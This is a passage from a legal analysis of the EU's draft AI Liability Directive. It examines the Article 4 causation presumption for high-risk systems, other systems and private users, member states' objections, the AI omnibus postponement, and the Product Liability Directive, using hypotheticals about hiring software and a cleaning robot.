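The list for deployers changed more. The 2022 text required input data to be relevant, and the update also required it to be sufficiently representative. If the employer set up the software with the CVs of its best engineers, all graduates of the same university, the data would be relevant but perhaps not representative. The update also added a separate ground for failing to monitor the system's operation or, where appropriate, to suspend its use. The 2022 text had mentioned these duties only together with the duty to follow the instructions.

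Belgium directed its objection about the inattentive attendant at this new ground, arguing that monitoring normally begins after an output, so a failure to monitor cannot have caused that output.

That is true if the engineer was the first applicant the software wrongly rejected, but earlier errors can serve as a warning, as with the robot's near misses. Suppose the software rejected all thirty applicants with foreign degrees in January, and several of them complained before the engineer applied in March. An employer monitoring the software would have had reason to suspend it by then, and a suspended system would not have rejected the engineer.

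The engineer would still need evidence of the January rejections to show that monitoring was reasonably likely to have made a difference. The employer could reply that thirty rejections were too few to reveal a pattern, or that the applicants were unqualified. Belgium prefers a presumption that the output caused the damage. This would not help the engineer, because that link is already clear, but it might have helped the pedestrian in the case where the attendant failed to press the emergency button.

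### General-purpose models

The final AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which the 2022 proposal did not account for. France objected that neither the disclosure rules nor the lists in Article 4 covered providers of these models, even providers with extra duties because their models pose a systemic risk. It also said the lists omitted other new duties, including training staff in AI and assessing effects on fundamental rights.

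The omissions mattered less for deployers because their list was not exhaustive. General-purpose models posed a harder problem. If the developer had built its hiring software on another company's language model, and the bias came from that model, the engineer could not have used Article 3 to obtain evidence from that company unless it also had the duties of a provider or deployer of the high-risk system.

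The presumption might still have been available, because Article 4(2) restricted claims against the providers of high-risk systems, not against everyone who supplied a component. The engineer could have sued the model's provider under the general condition (a), but would have had to show that the provider's duties were directly intended to prevent the damage. A court might well have doubted that rules on systemic risk were intended to prevent an applicant's loss of wages.

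### The postponed duties

The duties on which Article 4(2) and (3) relied do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

Stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. For systems embedded in regulated products, the deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to both providers and deployers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the delay was partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines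 for the technical standards.

If the directive had entered into force in January 2025, it would have covered only damage from January 2027 onwards, after the transposition period. Because of the delay, a developer of hiring software would not have owed the five listed duties for the following eleven months, so it could not have breached them. On a strict reading of "only where", no claimant could have used the presumption against such a developer during that time.

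Another reading would have favoured the engineer. Article 4(2) concerned providers of high-risk systems "subject to the requirements" of the AI Act. If those requirements did not yet apply, the restriction did not apply either, and the engineer could have relied on any suitable duty of care in national law. But disclosure would have been harder to obtain, because recital 19 envisaged orders against companies that already had to keep records under the AI Act. The claim against the employer would have been weakened less, because national duties of care could support it in any case.

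The AI omnibus removes machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime and has the Commission write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Article 4(2) listed only breaches of the AI Act, so a worker injured by an AI-controlled machine would probably have had to rely on the general condition (a), which recital 23 allowed for breaches of duties in sectoral laws.

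For some systems, the interval would have lasted well beyond 2028. According to the AI governance company Modulos, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the employer had bought its software in 2027 and never replaced it, an engineer rejected in 2031 could still have faced the argument that the developer had no listed duty to breach.

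## High-risk systems, other systems and private users

A claimant who met the three conditions would not always have received the presumption, because Article 4 added further tests. These depended on whether the AI Act classed the system as high-risk and whether the defendant used it professionally. The pedestrian hit by the cleaning robot could therefore have gained or lost the presumption because of the robot's legal classification, even if the accident and injury were the same.

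### High-risk systems

If the robot counted as high-risk, the court would have applied the presumption under Article 4(4) unless the cleaning firm showed that the pedestrian could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove that the dirty camera led to the failure to stop. Recital 27 mentions the documentation and logs that the AI Act requires as possible sources of this evidence. The firm might hand over the camera images, the record of the robot's commands and the technical manual, and argue that the pedestrian no longer needs the presumption.

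The European Commission expected this exception to encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them, since a firm without logs would struggle to use it. But the incentive was weaker than it looks, because clear camera images would settle the matter with or without the presumption. Article 4(4) would have mattered most where the cause could be found in the records, but only by an expert. In such a case, the presumption would have shifted the need for an expert from the pedestrian to the firm.

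The draft left open whether expertise is "reasonably accessible" when the claimant has to buy it. Hacker could not rule out that it is, but preferred a narrower reading because recital 21 aims to spare claimants expense and recital 27 mentions documentation and logs but not outside experts. The argument from recital 21 is weak because that recital concerns defendants who ignore disclosure orders. A better reason, found in Hacker's discussion of disclosure, is that the AI Act's documentation is meant for developers and regulators, not for claimants and judges. A pedestrian who receives the robot's logs but cannot afford an expert to read them has the evidence but not the expertise. On the narrower reading, the exception would mainly have affected claimants with their own experts, such as an insurer that had paid the pedestrian's hospital bills and taken over the claim.

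National rules on costs also affect what a claimant can afford. Sweden told the Council of the European Union that its legal aid covers most of a poorer party's own expenses but not the opponent's, which the losing side normally has to reimburse. A Swedish pedestrian might have had help paying for an expert but still have had to pay the firm's legal costs if the expert's report was inconclusive.

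Austria asked whether the presumption would lapse once a company had disclosed its evidence under Article 3. The wording suggests that it would not, because the evidence also had to be sufficient and the expertise accessible. A company could not have met that test merely by handing over thousands of log files that only the manufacturer can interpret.

France raised the case of a claimant who obtains an expert report that does not prove the causal link. If access to an expert were enough to remove the presumption, this claimant would have neither proof nor presumption. On a careful reading, the draft avoids that result, because inconclusive evidence is not "sufficient". However, a judge who ruled on Article 4(4) before the expert had examined the logs might overestimate their value as evidence, and the draft had no rule for reopening the question.

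### Systems that are not high-risk

For an AI system that is not high-risk, Article 4(5) would have allowed the court to apply the presumption only if it considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link between the fault and the system's output. A court that could not determine how difficult this was would have had to refuse to apply the presumption.

Recital 28 suggests that the court could weigh characteristics such as autonomy and opacity, which may make a system's inner workings very hard to explain in practice. The claimant would not have had to describe these characteristics or explain how they make proof harder. The pedestrian could simply point out that, to win, they would have to explain how twelve days of dust affected the robot's image-recognition software.

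*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers mostly at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, examines how hard it can be to give such an account. In one of its hypothetical cases, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. But vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the software, or someone may have jammed the sensors or hacked the robot's control units.

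Even if the software was the cause, several people could be at fault. The developer may have released an update that made the robot ignore uncertain detections, because earlier versions kept detecting obstacles that were not there and left streets dirty. Or the developer may have been slow to release a fix, the operator may have been slow to install it, or the remote supervisor may have been inattentive.

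An expert would need the technical documentation and the robot's data from the minutes around the collision. The raw sensor readings might rule out jamming, and the stroller might be missing from the robot's list of detected objects, if it kept one. The expert could then link the missed detection to the decision to keep driving. Fernández Llorca and colleagues thought this might establish a provisional case, but it would not exclude other explanations, such as an unbraked stroller rolling into the robot's path. The defendant could also show that the same robot stops correctly in slightly different light.

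In another case, a delivery drone strikes a child who runs towards it as it lands. If a single opaque model turns the drone's sensor readings directly into rotor speeds, there may be no list of obstacles to inspect.

These cases support a finding of excessive difficulty, especially since the researchers assumed that the defendant would cooperate and hand over its data. However, they deliberately chose the hardest kind of claim, against the developers of the AI components. The pedestrian has an easier task against the cleaning firm, because an expert could compare pictures taken through the dirty lens and a clean one. A court might find that proving a claim about training data is excessively difficult, while proving one about the dirty lens is considerably difficult but not excessively so.

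The pedestrian's evidence would also have had to be strong enough to make the camera's influence reasonably likely, as condition (b) required, but not so strong that the court thought full proof was possible. The two tests are compatible, since a cause can be likely and still unprovable, but only a fairly narrow range of cases would have met both.

Poland thought the test vague and expected courts to apply it inconsistently. It asked whether judges should consider the difficulty for claimants in general or for the particular claimant. The draft supports both readings, since recital 28 focuses on the AI system and Article 4(5) refers to difficulty "for the claimant". The answer could decide a case where the victim is a robotics engineer or a company with a large legal budget. France similarly feared that courts would treat injured people unequally because nobody knew the criteria.

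Disclosure orders under Article 3 did not cover these systems. According to recital 18, companies should not have to document lower-risk systems as thoroughly as high-risk ones. The pedestrian would have had to rely on national rules to obtain the logs, and if the firm refused to hand them over, the directive would not have let the court presume a breach. The missing logs would have made proof harder, but a strict judge might not have counted that difficulty under Article 4(5), because recital 28 attributes the difficulty to the nature of the AI system, not to a defendant's silence.

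Hacker considered the limit on disclosure the biggest problem with the procedure. The limit would have given developers little protection, because they faced disclosure about any product under the draft Product Liability Directive, a rule that remains in the final text. It would have protected businesses that only use AI, such as the cleaning firm.

### Risk classes in liability law

Belgium told the Council of the European Union that the AI Act's risk classes were a poor basis for rules of proof. What caused a system's output is no easier to prove when the system is lower-risk, so Belgium saw no reason to give people harmed by such systems less protection.

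The AI Act mostly classifies systems by what people use them for, which has little to do with how easy they are to explain. Hiring software counts as high-risk even if it ranks applicants with linear regression, a simple statistical method that Hacker expected the Act's definition of AI to include. A robot that steers with a large neural network may not count as high-risk, although no one can fully trace its decisions. Still, under the draft directive, the developer of the hiring software could have invoked Article 4(4), and the robot's victim could have satisfied Article 4(5). The classification decided which side had to persuade the court, and therefore which side was at a disadvantage if the court remained unsure.

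Hacker added that regulators and courts deal with different kinds of risk. If an application seriously harms five people in a society of one million, a regulator may reasonably leave it out of the high-risk class, but those five people still need compensation. Hacker also wanted liability law to treat some other systems as high-risk, including self-driving cars, which the AI Act exempts from its core duties, and software that prices insurance other than life and health cover.

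Denmark, by contrast, wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems. It argued that a presumption for all AI would press suppliers of lower-risk systems to pay for high-risk safeguards, undermining the AI Act's approach of matching duties to risk. The argument has some merit, because a firm that might have to disprove causation has good reason to keep logs that no law requires. But the draft did not extend the AI Act's duties to anyone new, and the cleaning firm could have avoided the presumption through basic cleaning. Under the Danish proposal, the firm's victim would have received no help from the directive unless the robot was high-risk.

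The Netherlands wanted to delete both Article 4(4) and Article 4(5), which it thought would almost completely undermine the presumption and lead to long disputes over whether it applied. It also noticed that a provider could influence the classification, because the AI Act allows a provider to conclude that a system in a listed category is not high-risk if it documents its reasons. A developer might decide that its recruitment tool merely converts CVs into a standard format, when the tool also deletes foreign degrees in the process. The Dutch government asked whether a rejected applicant could then argue in court that the tool was high-risk after all. The draft directive did not expressly answer this. Its definition referred to the AI Act's legal criteria, not to the provider's opinion, so a court could probably have decided for itself, but the applicant would have had to win that argument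 before obtaining a disclosure order.

Belgium also claimed that the directive did not cover systems banned by the AI Act, but Article 4(5) applied to any AI system "that is not a high-risk AI system", which includes banned systems. Victims of a banned system could have used the presumption, but on worse terms than victims of a lawful high-risk system, because they would have had to show that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove and could not have obtained disclosure under Article 3.

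Latvia pointed to strict liability as an option for banned systems, and Hacker proposed either strict liability or an irrebuttable presumption of both fault and causation. The case for changing the rules on causation is weaker than it first appears. Suppose an employer uses software that reads employees' emotions from their faces, which the AI Act generally prohibits at work, and denies someone a bonus because the software rated them as bored. The employer's fault is using the software at all. Without that fault there would have been no rating, so the employee can prove the link between fault and output without a presumption.

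### Private users

Article 4(6) limited the use of the presumption against people who used an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. A court could have applied it only if the user had "materially interfered" with the conditions in which the system operated, or had been required and able to determine those conditions and failed to do so.

Recital 29 bases this on whether the user's behaviour added to the risk. Someone who buys a robot that its provider has made safe for home use and switches it on for its intended purpose adds no risk, but a user who ignores the instructions when choosing where the robot works or how it performs may well add some. Hacker's example is an owner who puts an AI-controlled lawnmower on a gravel path, where it throws a pebble at a passer-by.

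Suppose the cleaning robot belongs to a resident who runs it in the shared hallway of an apartment building, where it knocks over a neighbour. The presumption can apply if the resident materially interfered with the robot's operation, for example by taping over a sensor because the robot kept stopping. It can also apply if the resident failed to set the operating conditions, for example by not marking the stairs as off-limits when the instructions required it. It does not apply if the resident only pressed the start button.

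It is less clear whether the presumption would have applied to a resident who left a camera dirty for twelve days. The resident would not have interfered with anything, and wiping a lens is not obviously a way of determining operating conditions. A court could have stretched the second situation to include cleaning, but recital 29 refers to choosing an area and setting performance conditions, not to maintenance. The presumption might therefore not have applied to a private owner, even though the same neglect exposed the cleaning firm to it.

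The neighbour would usually have had to find the breached duty in national law, because the AI Act's duties for deployers bind only professional users. Hacker noted that national tort law often requires people who set a system in motion to monitor it as far as they can control it. Breaching the instructions could be evidence of carelessness, as it was for the firm.

Articles 4(5) and 4(6) each limited the presumption with a separate "only where" condition, and recital 29 required all the other conditions to be met as well. A neighbour hurt by a household robot that was not high-risk would therefore have had to satisfy both paragraphs. Hacker, however, treated claims against consumers separately from claims about systems that are not high-risk.

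| Robot and defendant | Further test | If the court remains unsure |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk robot, cleaning firm | The firm shows that the pedestrian can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise | The presumption applies |
| Other robot, cleaning firm | The court finds the link excessively difficult to prove | No presumption |
| Other robot, private owner | The court makes the same finding, and the owner interfered materially or failed to set operating conditions | No presumption |

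This combination would have meant that the presumption rarely applied against private users, because the behaviour that satisfies Article 4(6) often has an effect that is easy to see. For example, a claimant could show why a lawnmower threw gravel without understanding its software, so a court might well have found that proof was not excessively difficult.

Hacker nevertheless defended the inclusion of consumers, because their victims may find causation as hard to prove as a company's victims do. The Netherlands agreed that private users should normally be exempt but wanted each country to be free to decide otherwise. The draft's minimum harmonisation already came close to allowing this.

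### The test in the Product Liability Directive

The pedestrian and the neighbour could also sue the robot's manufacturer. Article 10 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), the Product Liability Directive, also contains an excessive difficulty test. In principle, the claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after any disclosure of evidence. The claimant must also show that whatever the court is to presume is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

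As DataGuidance explains, under recital 48 claimants must give arguments for the difficulty but need not prove it or explain an AI system's specific characteristics. Recital 28 of the AI Liability Directive contained a similar rule about those characteristics. The test in Article 10 applies to every kind of product, so a court does not have to decide whether a robot is high-risk.

Article 10 also contains presumptions that are easier for claimants to invoke. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect.

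These presumptions cover more of the claim than Article 4 did. The pedestrian does not have to work out whether the software or the brakes failed, because the manufacturer is liable for both. The pedestrian could also argue that a safe robot should not move when its camera is too dirty to detect people, which would make the firm's neglect evidence of a design defect.

Belgium preferred the presumptions in Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive as a model and thought it would have been more efficient to put special rules for AI into that directive. That would have made the law simpler, but the directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. If a safe robot injures a pedestrian only because the firm using it ignored the instructions, the pedestrian cannot rely on Article 10.

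The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, except property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The rejected engineer therefore has no claim under it, because neither discrimination nor wages lost through a rejection count as damage on their own. A shopping centre whose floor the robot has scratched has no claim either, because only natural persons can claim for their losses.

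The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. If the cleaning firm bought its robot in 2025, a pedestrian it injures in 2030 will have to rely on the old product liability rules, which contain no such test.
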